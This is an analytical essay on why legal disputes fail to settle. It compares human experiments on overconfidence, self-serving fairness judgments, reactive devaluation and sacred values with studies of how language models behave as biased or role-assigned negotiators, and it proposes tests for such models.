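In Gans's model, a forecast from outside the dispute can prevent a trial. Either party can buy a perfect prediction of the verdict from an independent supplier. A party that buys the prediction shows it to the other side if it is favourable, and the other side correctly takes silence to mean that the prediction was unfavourable. A dispute that would have gone to trial then ends with the defendant paying roughly the full award or the plaintiff dropping the case. This depends on a neutral forecaster. If each party instead asked a model that it had instructed to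 argue its case, and the model was as confident as the debaters, the two forecasts could widen the disagreement.

### Newer models judging their own work

Research shows that newer models are still overconfident about their own work, even without an opponent. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate, from the finished work, how likely each solution was to be correct.

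| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before any work began, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 99%. The models' estimates were most accurate when the prompt told them to look for bugs, which fits the result of the debate prompt about weaknesses.

The models tested in *Blind Spots* (2026) predicted their chance of completing command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. All were overconfident on both the easier and the harder set of tasks. On the harder set, the gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rate fell.

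A model can be badly overconfident and still tend to give its stronger cases higher estimates. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model chose open mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of settling each one. Its estimates for 87 of them averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it solved 9. Yet in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. If a model behaved this way in lawsuits, a client could learn to discount its estimates and still benefit from its ranking of the cases.

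Models are not always overconfident, though. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence varied with the set of questions and grew with difficulty. In one set of estimation tasks, models that only had to come within 20 years of the right answer were 80.5% confident and right 92.0% of the time, but they were overconfident when the margin was narrowest. Reasoning models' confidence also tracked their accuracy more closely.

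If lawsuits followed the same pattern, the two sides' errors could partly cancel. Suppose the plaintiff has an easy case, with a 90% chance of winning, but is underconfident and puts it at 80%. The defendant has a 10% chance but puts it at 30%. With the award and costs from the illustration, the plaintiff wants at least $70,000 and the defendant will pay up to $80,000, so they can settle. Any settlement below $80,000 would be a mistake for the plaintiff, because a trial would bring her that much on average after costs. Miscalibration can therefore produce a bad deal as well as an impasse. Impasse is more likely in close cases, where both sides can overrate their chances at once.

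### Testing win estimates in a negotiation

A limited search found no experiment that records a model's estimate of its chance of winning and then has it negotiate with that outcome as the alternative to a deal. The nearest work is *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), in which models play the disputants and a mediator. It measures how often mediation succeeds and the risk of litigation, which is different from a disputant's own estimate of its chance of winning.

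A proper test would start with case files whose odds the experimenter knows, perhaps because a fixed panel of judges has decided each file many times. The experimenter would give the same file to a plaintiff's model, a defendant's model and a model with no side. Each would estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning under a rule that rewards honesty. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If a model believes the chance is p and reports q, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Separate copies of the models should negotiate, so that stating an estimate does not influence the offers.

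The negotiating models would then discuss a settlement. They would know the award and the trial costs, but their instructions would not include a reservation value. If their estimates drive their offers, each extra percentage point in the plaintiff's estimate should raise the lowest settlement it accepts by about $1,000 in a $100,000 case. To test whether overconfidence causes the failures, the experimenter would repeat the talks after giving both sides the panel's true odds, and would run the whole experiment with cheap and expensive trials. If overconfidence were the cause, pairs whose estimates broke the settlement condition would usually go to trial in the original talks and usually settle once they had the true odds. If they settled just as often in both versions, the models' stated confidence would have little effect on their bargaining.

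## Self-serving fairness judgments in models given a side

A plaintiff who predicts the verdict correctly may still refuse to settle because she considers the offer unfair. More than one outcome can often be considered fair, and people tend to prefer the one that favours them. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment by Messick and Sentis, who told participants that one person had earned $25 for seven hours of work and asked what someone who had worked ten hours should get. Participants in the role of the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those in the role of the seven-hour worker said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. Both rules are defensible, but the average answer was closer to equal hourly pay among the participants who gained from it.

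### The injury case

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same file on a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver who had hit him from behind. The collision happened at a junction with poor sight lines, and no witness saw it. The driver admitted to drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicted on whether this had affected him. The motorcyclist may have been careless too, and under Texas law he would get nothing if he was more to blame than the driver. The researchers chose a messy case because they expected a simple one to leave less room for bias.

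Each student was randomly assigned to be the plaintiff or the defendant. Before negotiating with a student on the other side, each guessed what the judge had awarded and named a settlement that would be fair from a neutral third party's point of view. On average, plaintiffs' guesses at the award were $14,527 higher than defendants', and their fair settlements were $17,709 higher. Both groups had read the same pages and their roles were random, so the averages should have been about equal. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour. The further apart a pair's judgments were, the longer they took to settle and the more often they failed to.

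Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found a similar link in a simulated strike, where the size of the two sides' bias predicted how long the strike lasted. Extra background information increased the bias, perhaps because it gave each side more facts to choose from.

These links do not prove that bias causes impasse, since a stubborn student might both exaggerate her case and refuse to compromise. In 1995 the same researchers tested the cause by changing when people learned their role, and Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Some participants learned their role before reading the file and others only afterwards. Everyone knew their role by the time they bargained and had the same reasons to want a good settlement, so any difference had to come from how they had read the file. In both experiments, pairs who knew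 their roles before reading settled less often, though Hippel and Hoeppner describe their effect as substantially smaller. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, similarly conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

In Babcock and colleagues' own version of the case, both students submitted a sealed offer every five minutes for half an hour. If the offers overlapped, they settled at the midpoint. If not, each side usually paid another $5,000 in legal fees, so a disagreement about the verdict became expensive when it prevented a settlement. The 39 pairs that settled had disagreed about the judge's award by an average of $6,562, compared with $41,800 for the ten that did not.

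The average fees in the results imply that a pair that never settled paid $25,000 on each side, or $50,000 together, in a case where the award was $30,560. Settling in the first round would have saved such a pair the full $50,000, which is more than the $41,800 gap between the two sides' predictions in the average failing pair. After one missed round, the pair had already spent $10,000 and could save only $40,000. By the settlement condition, the average failing pair then had no price that both sides would accept, unless one of them revised its prediction.

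Listing the weaknesses of one's own case raised the settlement rate and brought the two sides' predictions closer together. Telling students about the bias did not help. Those who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

### From parties to lawyers

A model that bargains for a client is in a lawyer's position rather than a litigant's. Spamann (2024) cites a warning by the legal scholars Eigen and Listokin that being a party and being an advocate may trigger different psychological processes. A lawyer doesn't receive the award but has a professional reason to look for the best arguments for one side.

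Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave a version of the injury case to 468 law students, each acting as counsel for one side. They raised all the sums by half for inflation, making the claim $150,000, and offered prizes for the guesses closest to the award. They also changed the fairness question from what a neutral third party would think to what the student would consider fair "irrespective of the judge's award". Half of the students first read about the bias and listed the weaknesses of their client's case.

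The table shows how much higher the plaintiff's side was than the defendant's, as a share of the claim, to make the experiments easier to compare.

| Experiment | Gap in predicted award | Gap in fair settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues, students as parties | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Babcock and colleagues, students as parties | 21.8% | not reported |
| Babcock and colleagues, after listing weaknesses | 4.7% | not reported |
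| Stark and Milyavsky, students as lawyers | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Stark and Milyavsky, after listing weaknesses | −2.0% | 10.5% |

The students acting as lawyers predicted the award with little bias. Those who had not listed weaknesses showed a small, only marginally significant gap between the two sides' predictions, and listing weaknesses eliminated it. The students' views of a fair settlement still depended on their side, and listing weaknesses hardly changed that.

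One explanation is that a prediction has a right answer, so a reminder of contrary evidence can correct it. A student who has listed five weaknesses can expect the judge to award less and still feel that her client deserves more. The new wording probably contributed too, because it invited students to give their own opinion, and a lawyer can think that an injured client should get more than the courts allow without making a factual mistake.

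Stark and Milyavsky did not study the negotiations that followed, so nobody knows whether the remaining fairness gap would have prevented settlements. Babcock and colleagues measured settlements, but not how listing weaknesses affected fairness judgments. Failures to settle dropped sharply after students listed weaknesses, which suggests that predictions mattered more than fairness judgments, unless the gap in fairness judgments shrank too. A test of models therefore needs to ask them for both predictions and fairness judgments, then let them bargain.

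### Models with a share in the outcome

No published experiment seems to have taken models through the whole injury case, from reading the file to settling, though existing studies each test part of it. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) comes closest to testing a fairness judgment with something at stake. It asked four models to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently.

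One of their examples shows why such problems allow bias. Suppose Ann values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving Ann the first and third objects and Ben the second produces the highest total value, with 80 for Ann and 40 for Ben. Giving Ann the first object and Ben the other two gives the most to whoever gets less, with 45 for Ann and 65 for Ben. Giving Ann the third object and Ben the first, and throwing the second away, leaves each with 35. If Ann sincerely believed that fairness means the highest total value, and Ben that it means giving the most to whoever gets less, both would be making self-serving judgments.

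Hosseini and Khanna gave models two problems with the same structure, one to solve as an outsider and one in which the model was a recipient. In the human experiment they were following, people's answers did not differ significantly between the two. The models' answers changed, but not in a consistent direction. In further tests that gave the model the role of different recipients, some answers favoured the model and others sacrificed its share to benefit someone else.

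This is weak evidence for a self-serving bias, which should consistently favour the model. The shifts may reflect how unstable the models' answers were in general. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division only once in 100 attempts at one problem when it had to work out the division itself, but more than 80% of the time when it could pick from a list of divisions of the same goods. Answers also changed with the order in which the prompt named the people or goods. Changing a recipient to "you" in the prompt may therefore change the answer even if the model has no preference for its own share.

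The models also divided goods as planners, with no opponent who could refuse, and had no long file of conflicting evidence to read selectively. All four, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. The experiment shows that a role can change a model's idea of a fair division, but not that this happens in the same way as it did for the students.

### Models instructed to act as lawyers

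*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) used longer and more ambiguous material. Llama 3.3 70B and o1 summarised 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, either with no assigned role or as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties. Other models then listed the facts in each ruling, labelled them as helpful or harmful to one side, and checked which of them appeared in each summary.

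The slant in the choice of facts was small. In criminal cases, when GPT-4o labelled the facts, the defence lawyer's summaries included helpful facts at a rate 1.2 percentage points higher than harmful ones. For the prosecutor the difference was 0.1 points. Summaries written without a role had a larger difference, 4.7 points in the defence's favour. When DeepSeek did the labelling, the figures were 4.1, 1.9 and 4.8 respectively. These gaps were mostly smaller than the variation between versions of the measurement, so the choice of facts provides little evidence that the defence role created a bias.

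Human readers noticed a much clearer difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged that every summary o1 wrote as a defence lawyer favoured the defence, but fewer than 20% of those it wrote as a prosecutor did. A summary can therefore favour one side through its wording and emphasis, even when its balance of facts is nearly the same as in the summary written for the other side.

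However, the difference between the summaries may show only that the models followed instructions. Cho and colleagues told the defence lawyer to summarise the arguments supporting the client and refute likely counterarguments, while they told the prosecutor to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. A test equivalent to the injury case would give both sides identical instructions apart from the name of the client. Without the models' predictions for a similar case, the summaries also cannot show whether writing for one side affected the models' judgment.

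### Motivation without a side

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, instead tried to motivate models to reach a particular conclusion without giving them a side. They repeated four political opinion experiments with ten models, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law. Those who learned which party supported it, and expected to have to justify their own party loyalty, moved closer to their party's position.

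The models did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues ranked the versions of each experiment by average support among people and among models, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means they are identical. The models' average correlations across the experiments ranged from −0.08 to 0.42. Many models also declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four experiments.

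We would not expect a model without a party to defend one. The models had no stated politics, so where the original results differed by party, Pate and colleagues compared them with Democrats, because earlier research suggests that most models lean left. Their result shows that the wording that motivates people is not enough to motivate a model, but we can infer little from it about a model given a side to defend.

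A 2025 preprint by Dash and colleagues, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion, as its title indicates. According to Pate and colleagues, that experiment gave models personas with traits such as political affiliation and gender. The two results are compatible if a model reasons in a partisan way only when the prompt gives it a partisan persona. Pate and colleagues suggest that any motivation a model shows may depend heavily on its persona.

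In one check that complicates this explanation, they gave some of the models personas matching the participants in an experiment and still did not find the human pattern. But that experiment was about attitudes to fracking and carbon nanotubes, and its main finding was that politicised information reduced support and that warnings or corrections restored it. A persona's party may have mattered less there than in the experiment on the energy law, so the check cannot rule out a persona effect. The injury case is closer to the persona experiments, because each participant is given a side.

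### Favour towards an assigned identity

A single sentence in a prompt can change what a model favours. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of positive and negative words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each. When the other name was Gemini, GPT-4o answered in its own favour 98.4% of the time in its public chat window, but only 52.7% of the time, about chance, through the interface that software developers use.

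Unlike the developers' version, the public version apparently begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. When the researchers added a similar line to the developers' version, GPT-4o favoured its own name 94.3% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured GPT over Gemini only 0.2% of the time. The effect appeared even for an invented model called Kingo, which the models could not have known about from their training. An exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not significantly favour either name when told that it was ChatGPT.

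The preference also extended to companies. GPT-4o preferred OpenAI to Google when the prompt said it was ChatGPT, and Google to OpenAI when the prompt said it was Gemini. A model told that it represents the plaintiff might come to favour the plaintiff in the same way, but Lehr and colleagues did not test this. The cases differ because a client is not the model or its maker, and a lawyer can represent someone without admiring them. The experiment also had the model pair names with pleasant words, which does not require reading evidence. It shows that a model's preferences can depend on its assigned role, but not that the role changes how the model interprets the facts.

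### Arguing for a client and believing the client

A lawyer can tell the other side that a case is worth $50,000 while advising her client to accept $30,000. Her judgment is self-serving only if she believes the higher figure. Some evidence suggests that people do believe such inflated figures. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment in which participants acting as prosecutors and defence lawyers made biased predictions of a court's ruling, even when offered €100 for accuracy.

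An experimenter can't pay a model to be honest in the same way, but can ask for its estimate in different settings. Suppose a copy of the model with no role reads the file and estimates the award at $30,000. The plaintiff's model then gives three estimates, one in a message to the other side, one in a confidential memo to its client, and one after the experimenter releases it from the role and asks for a neutral opinion. The table shows three possible results.

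| What the plaintiff's model is doing | Message to the other side | Memo to the client | After release from the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | $50,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Playing a confident plaintiff's lawyer throughout | $50,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Misjudging the case | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The memo matters most to the client because an inflated figure may lead them to turn down a good offer, whether the model is playing a part or has misjudged the evidence. The estimate after the model is released from its role is more useful for finding the cause, because a return to $30,000 suggests that the role prompt produced the bias.

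An estimate that stays at $50,000 is harder to interpret, because by then the conversation contains the model's own arguments for the plaintiff, and the model may just be staying consistent with them. The experimenter could delete those arguments and ask again. If the estimate then fell to $30,000, the bias would have come from what the model wrote in the role rather than from how it read the file. The defendant's model needs the same checks, because a model released from its role might give a middling figure to sound neutral.

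These estimates should come from copies of the model that don't negotiate, as in the test for overconfidence. Pate and colleagues found that models' opinions followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did, so a model that assesses the evidence fairly may still give an unfair estimate or make a poor offer.

### The injury case as a test for models

A full test would need new case files, because the original experiment is probably in the models' training text, and changing the names and sums might not hide the resemblance. Using several dozen invented disputes, each with evidence on both sides, would also show whether the bias depends on the details of one accident. Because roles are assigned at random, the experimenter does not need to know what each case is worth to measure the bias.

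The instructions for the two sides should be identical except for the client's name. Each model would estimate the judge's award and name a fair settlement, from a neutral point of view in some runs and in its own opinion in others. Fresh copies would then negotiate under the rules that Babcock and colleagues used, so that their results could be compared with the students'. Another version of the prompt would add instructions to argue for the client, like those Cho and colleagues used. This would separate the effect of having a client from the effect of being told to argue.

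A typical language model's internal processing of each word depends only on that word and those before it, so the model's role can affect how it processes the evidence in the file only if the role comes first. Even if the role comes last, the model can still pick out the parts of the file that help its side when it writes its answer, which is harder for a person working from memory. The model's bias might therefore depend less on the order than the students' did.

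To see whether the bias arises in the answer itself, a third version would have the model write a neutral assessment of the case before it learned its role. The three orders would then produce different patterns:

| Cause of the gap between the two sides | Role, then file | File, then role | File, neutral assessment, then role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role affects how the model processes the evidence | large | small | small |
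| The role affects which evidence the model uses in its answer | large | large | probably small |
| The role affects only the figure the model states | large | large | large |

If the gap were the same size in all three orders, the explanation for the students' bias would not fit the models, though the gap could still prevent deals. The experimenter could ask some models to list the weaknesses of their client's case and only tell others about the bias. Listing weaknesses should help a model that had neglected the contrary evidence, as it helped the students, but might do little for one that was only playing a part.

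Testing whether biased judgments cause impasse requires comparing settlement rates as well as estimates. If role-first pairs disagreed more and settled less often than role-last pairs, the result would match the human experiments. The original experiment had only 49 pairs, enough to detect a drop in failures to settle from 35% to 4%. Reliably detecting a drop from 20% to 10% would take about 200 pairs in each version.

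The legal fees would need to vary too. Suppose the models disagreed about the award by as little as the law students who acted as lawyers did, about $5,400 on a $100,000 claim. With fees of $5,000 a round on each side, settling in the first round would save $50,000, and the disagreement alone would not prevent a deal until the final round. If the fees were $500 a round, the saving would be only $5,000, and the same disagreement could prevent a deal from the start.

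## Devaluing an offer because of who makes it

A plaintiff with a fair view of her case may still reject a good settlement because the defendant proposed it. This is called reactive devaluation, and it need not depend only on who makes the offer. According to *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008), people also tend to value a concession less once someone has offered it.

Ross reported in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995) that he had tested both effects with Constance Stillinger and other colleagues. During the Cold War, the researchers asked passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both countries evenly, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from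 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan's name raised the analysts' figure by 10 points and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36, so most of the difference came from distrust of the opponent.

The other experiment concerned Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises. The university could sell some of the shares immediately, or set a deadline for reform and sell all of them if South Africa missed it. The students tended to see whichever plan the university was supposedly about to adopt as the smaller concession. The opponent was the same throughout, and only the plan on offer changed.

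Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, used real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated a plan written by their own government less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. In another comparison, Jewish hawks thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, while Jewish doves did not. Shared nationality was therefore not enough to make the hawks trust a proposal.

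### What an offer reveals about the person making it

It can be reasonable to rate an offer lower because of who makes it. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when a proposal's value is uncertain, it is reasonable to treat other people's support for it as evidence. Suppose the bicycle buyer would value a sound bicycle at $60 and one with a cracked frame at $20, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that this one is sound. On average it is worth $52 to him, so he would pay $50. But the seller knows the state of the frame. If sellers of cracked bicycles are twice as likely to offer theirs at $50 as sellers of sound ones, her offer lowers the chance that the frame is sound to two thirds and the bicycle's average value to about $47, so he should refuse.

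If the bicycle was sound, the buyer's refusal leaves both him and the seller worse off, but the cause is private information rather than bias. If his own mechanic had already inspected the frame, her offer would tell him nothing new about the bicycle, and any drop in his valuation would be reactive devaluation in the strict sense.

The buyer would still learn from the offer that a seller who will take $50 may take $45, which is a good reason to make a counter-offer. But that does not make buying at $50 any worse compared with no sale.

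The human experiments do not fully separate bias from inference. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet weapons than an American passer-by, and his support for a plan was some evidence that it suited the Soviet Union. A peace plan also leaves much to interpretation, and someone who believes an adversary wrote it has reason to expect the vague parts to be read the adversary's way. Maoz and colleagues examined how such differences in interpretation contribute to devaluation in their third study.

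### How much devaluation prevents a deal

A buyer with a limit of V dollars who discounts any offer from the seller by a fraction d accepts a price p only if p ≤ (1 − d)V. If the seller's limit is s, no price suits them both once d exceeds 1 − s/V. For the bicycle, with limits of $40 and $60, that happens when the discount is more than a third. If the limits were $57 and $60, a discount of just over 5% would be enough.

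When two litigants are both overconfident, each one's error narrows the settlement range, so the errors add up. Negotiators who devalue each other's offers do less damage, because only the person receiving an offer discounts it. If the bicycle buyer discounts the seller's offers by 40% but she takes his at face value, he will accept no price above $36 from her, so her offers of $40 or more fail. He can still propose $50 himself, and she will accept. The sale is lost only if he never makes an offer or if she also discounts his offers heavily.

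### Identical texts under different names

A brief search found no experiment in which negotiating models received the same offer under different names. In a related study, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested how agents use information about the other side when bargaining over several issues at once. Agents given information about the other side's preferences described those preferences accurately in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. A model might therefore draw a sensible conclusion from who made an offer but not use it in its reply.

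The experiment closest to a test of devaluation used statements of opinion instead of offers. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contentious topics, 4,800 in all. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large, all now old. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, once under each of ten descriptions of the source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One description gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

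When the source was hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered all four models' scores, and DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 points. On international politics, scores fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. Because agreement was already so high, a favourable source could raise scores only slightly, so falls were easier to detect than rises.

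The Chinese model rated Chinese speakers more harshly than the other models did, so these drops in score do not look like hostility towards an opposing side. Germani and Spitale suggest that models rate a statement partly by whether it fits the views expected of its supposed author. In the individual cases they examined, scores dropped furthest when the statement contradicted the policy or system of that author's country.

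| Statement | Judge | Agreement when "a person" wrote it | Supposed nationality | Agreement with nationality given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is an independent state | DeepSeek | 85% | Chinese | 0% |
| The press should be free of government control | DeepSeek | 95% | Chinese | 20% |
| Ukraine is in the right and Russia in the wrong | DeepSeek | 95% | Chinese | 15% |
| Health care should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | American | 0% |

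The effect varied by topic. DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were credited to a Chinese person, and slightly less when they were credited to an American. On environmental policy, the researchers found no bias against Chinese authors.

The models did not favour their own side either. All except o3-mini agreed less with statements when told they had written them. Three of the four also agreed slightly less with statements when they were credited to an unspecified language model than when the source was hidden, but each difference was under one point.

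A buyer who judges offers by what he expects from the seller would be suspicious of a low price if she had haggled hard until then, because the offer was unexpectedly good. If he simply disliked her, he would rate all her offers lower, so an experimenter could tell the two effects apart by varying how generous the offer is. A model might also show no bias in a negotiation, because working out what a deal is worth is a different task from agreeing with an opinion, and the source might matter less when the model can calculate its gain.

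### Arbitrary groups, stakes and reputation

A negotiator also knows which side each party is on. Psychologists study its effect by dividing people into meaningless groups and asking them to share out points. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, did the same with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents were in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without the group labels and with or without the record of those rounds.

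Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to a member of the other group. The agent could keep points for itself in only one of the task's two versions, so giving points away reduced its own total only in that version.

| Model | Effect of label, giving is free | Effect of label, giving is costly | Added effect of history, giving is costly |
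|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Among the twelve models with a large label effect when giving required no sacrifice, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the agents had to give something up. The wording of the no-sacrifice version seems to have prompted the agents to act as loyal group members. Deleting the sentence that told GPT-4.1-mini it would receive nothing reduced its all-or-nothing splits from over half of the total to a quarter. Negotiators also give something up when they concede, so the smaller figures are the better guide to how much a label alone would matter in a negotiation.

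The groups' observed behaviour mattered more. When Chen replaced the real record with invented ones, favouritism almost disappeared if both groups had been treated equally, and reversed if the agent's own group had favoured the other. An individual's record could also outweigh the label. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. A model that behaved this way in a negotiation would probably trust an opponent with a record of fair offers. But if the record showed its colleagues rejecting every offer from the other side, it might reject them too.

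GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds of play, but it responded strongly to an invented record in which the groups were sharply divided. Its even splits therefore do not show that it would stay impartial in a bitter dispute.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found that whether the other side is human can also affect how agents treat it. They put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had each choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others, where more for one meant less for the other. The agents favoured their own group. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them the other group was entirely human, but it could return if the agents were unsure whether the others were really human.

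Wang and colleagues explain this as a bias absorbed from human text and held back by a learned norm about treating humans well. The allocation results fit that explanation but do not test where the bias or the norm comes from. The agents also gave up nothing by favouring their group, and label effects in Chen's experiment were largest under that condition. Even so, a model might treat an offer from a person differently from the same offer from another model.

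### People's reaction to an AI label

The reverse question, how people treat a party they believe to be an AI, needs separate evidence. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied it with 2,234 people in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. Players in groups of three had to divide 12 points, and any two of them could make a deal without the third. The screen described each opponent as human or AI, although every player was human.

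In groups that included both players labeled AI and players labeled human, those labeled AI earned about 18% less per round. They received opening offers about 0.7 points lower on average, and were part of 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labeled human. Most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human.

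The label seems to have changed how the players divided the gains more than whether they reached a deal. Each group shared a fixed sum, so average earnings should fall only if the group failed to agree or took longer. Groups in which every player appeared as AI earned £0.77 per person per round, compared with £0.81 in groups where everyone appeared as human. The experiment measured the offers people made to supposed AIs, whereas reactive devaluation concerns how people judge the offers they receive. Still, the result suggests that a model could bargain without bias and get its client a worse deal because of how people respond to the AI label. Experimenters who pair models with people would have to avoid counting this response as the model's own failure.

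### Testing the same offer from different sources

A direct test would show a model one offer and change only who made it. Suppose the model acts for the bicycle buyer, whose limit is $60, and the offer is $50 with delivery and a new tyre included. The experimenter states what each term is worth to the client, so the offer has a correct value that does not depend on its source. Separate copies of the model would see it under different descriptions:

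| Presented as | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| An offer with no stated source | The model's ordinary valuation |
| A suggestion from the client's own adviser | Whether the model favours its own side |
| A mediator's proposal | Whether any outside source lowers the rating |
| The seller's offer | The full effect of the opponent as source |
| Terms drawn at random, which the seller passes on | Whether the effect remains when the offer reveals nothing about the seller |

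Before replying, each copy would privately state the deal's value in dollars and rate its appeal from 0 to 100. It would then accept or refuse, knowing that refusal ends the talks, so it would have no good reason to hold out for a better price. The offer's wording should stay the same throughout, because agents may also react to a hostile tone. As in the earlier tests, some copies should reply without giving a score. Cosentino and colleagues found that requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

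If the model got the dollar figure right but gave the offer a lower appeal score when it came from the seller, it would have understood the offer but devalued it because of its source. This would matter for impasse only if the model also refused more of the seller's offers than identical ones from the mediator. The experiment should therefore include offers that leave the client only a dollar or two better off, where a small devaluation could change the decision.

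A second version would replace the stated values with descriptions that leave room for doubt, such as a bicycle "in good condition". A lower rating for the seller's offer would then be partly reasonable, and the researchers could use the randomly drawn terms to measure how much of the drop remained without that reason. To repeat the divestment experiment, they would describe two packages, tell the model that the seller had offered one of them, and switch which one between runs. If the model ranked each package lower when the seller offered it, the offer itself would be lowering the package's value to the model.

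Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, suggests that neutral third parties can help overcome reactive devaluation, and the mediator's version would test that remedy as well. The prompt should state that the mediator has no stake and cannot impose a settlement, because Bland and Ross warn that people often respond coolly to proposals from powerful third parties. Chen's results suggest running every version under three conditions, in which the seller has kept her past promises, has broken them, or is a stranger. If the model discounted offers only after broken promises, that would be ordinary caution. If it also discounted offers from a seller who had kept her promises, on terms whose value it knew, that would be hard to defend to a client.

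## Refusing to trade what is treated as sacred

A negotiator who holds a value sacred may reject every sum offered for it, and a larger sum can make the refusal firmer. This differs from discounting the other side's offers, since a negotiator who does that will still accept an offer that is generous enough.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, argue that members of a moral community treat a sacred value as infinitely important, so they object to comparing it with money as well as to trading it. They asked 228 people to judge a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Tetlock and colleagues call this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a life against money. In the other version, he had to choose which of two sick boys would get the only liver, a tragic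 trade-off between one life and another. The table shows people's average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

| The director's choice | He decided quickly | He thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| A child or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child or another | 4.37 | 3.18 |

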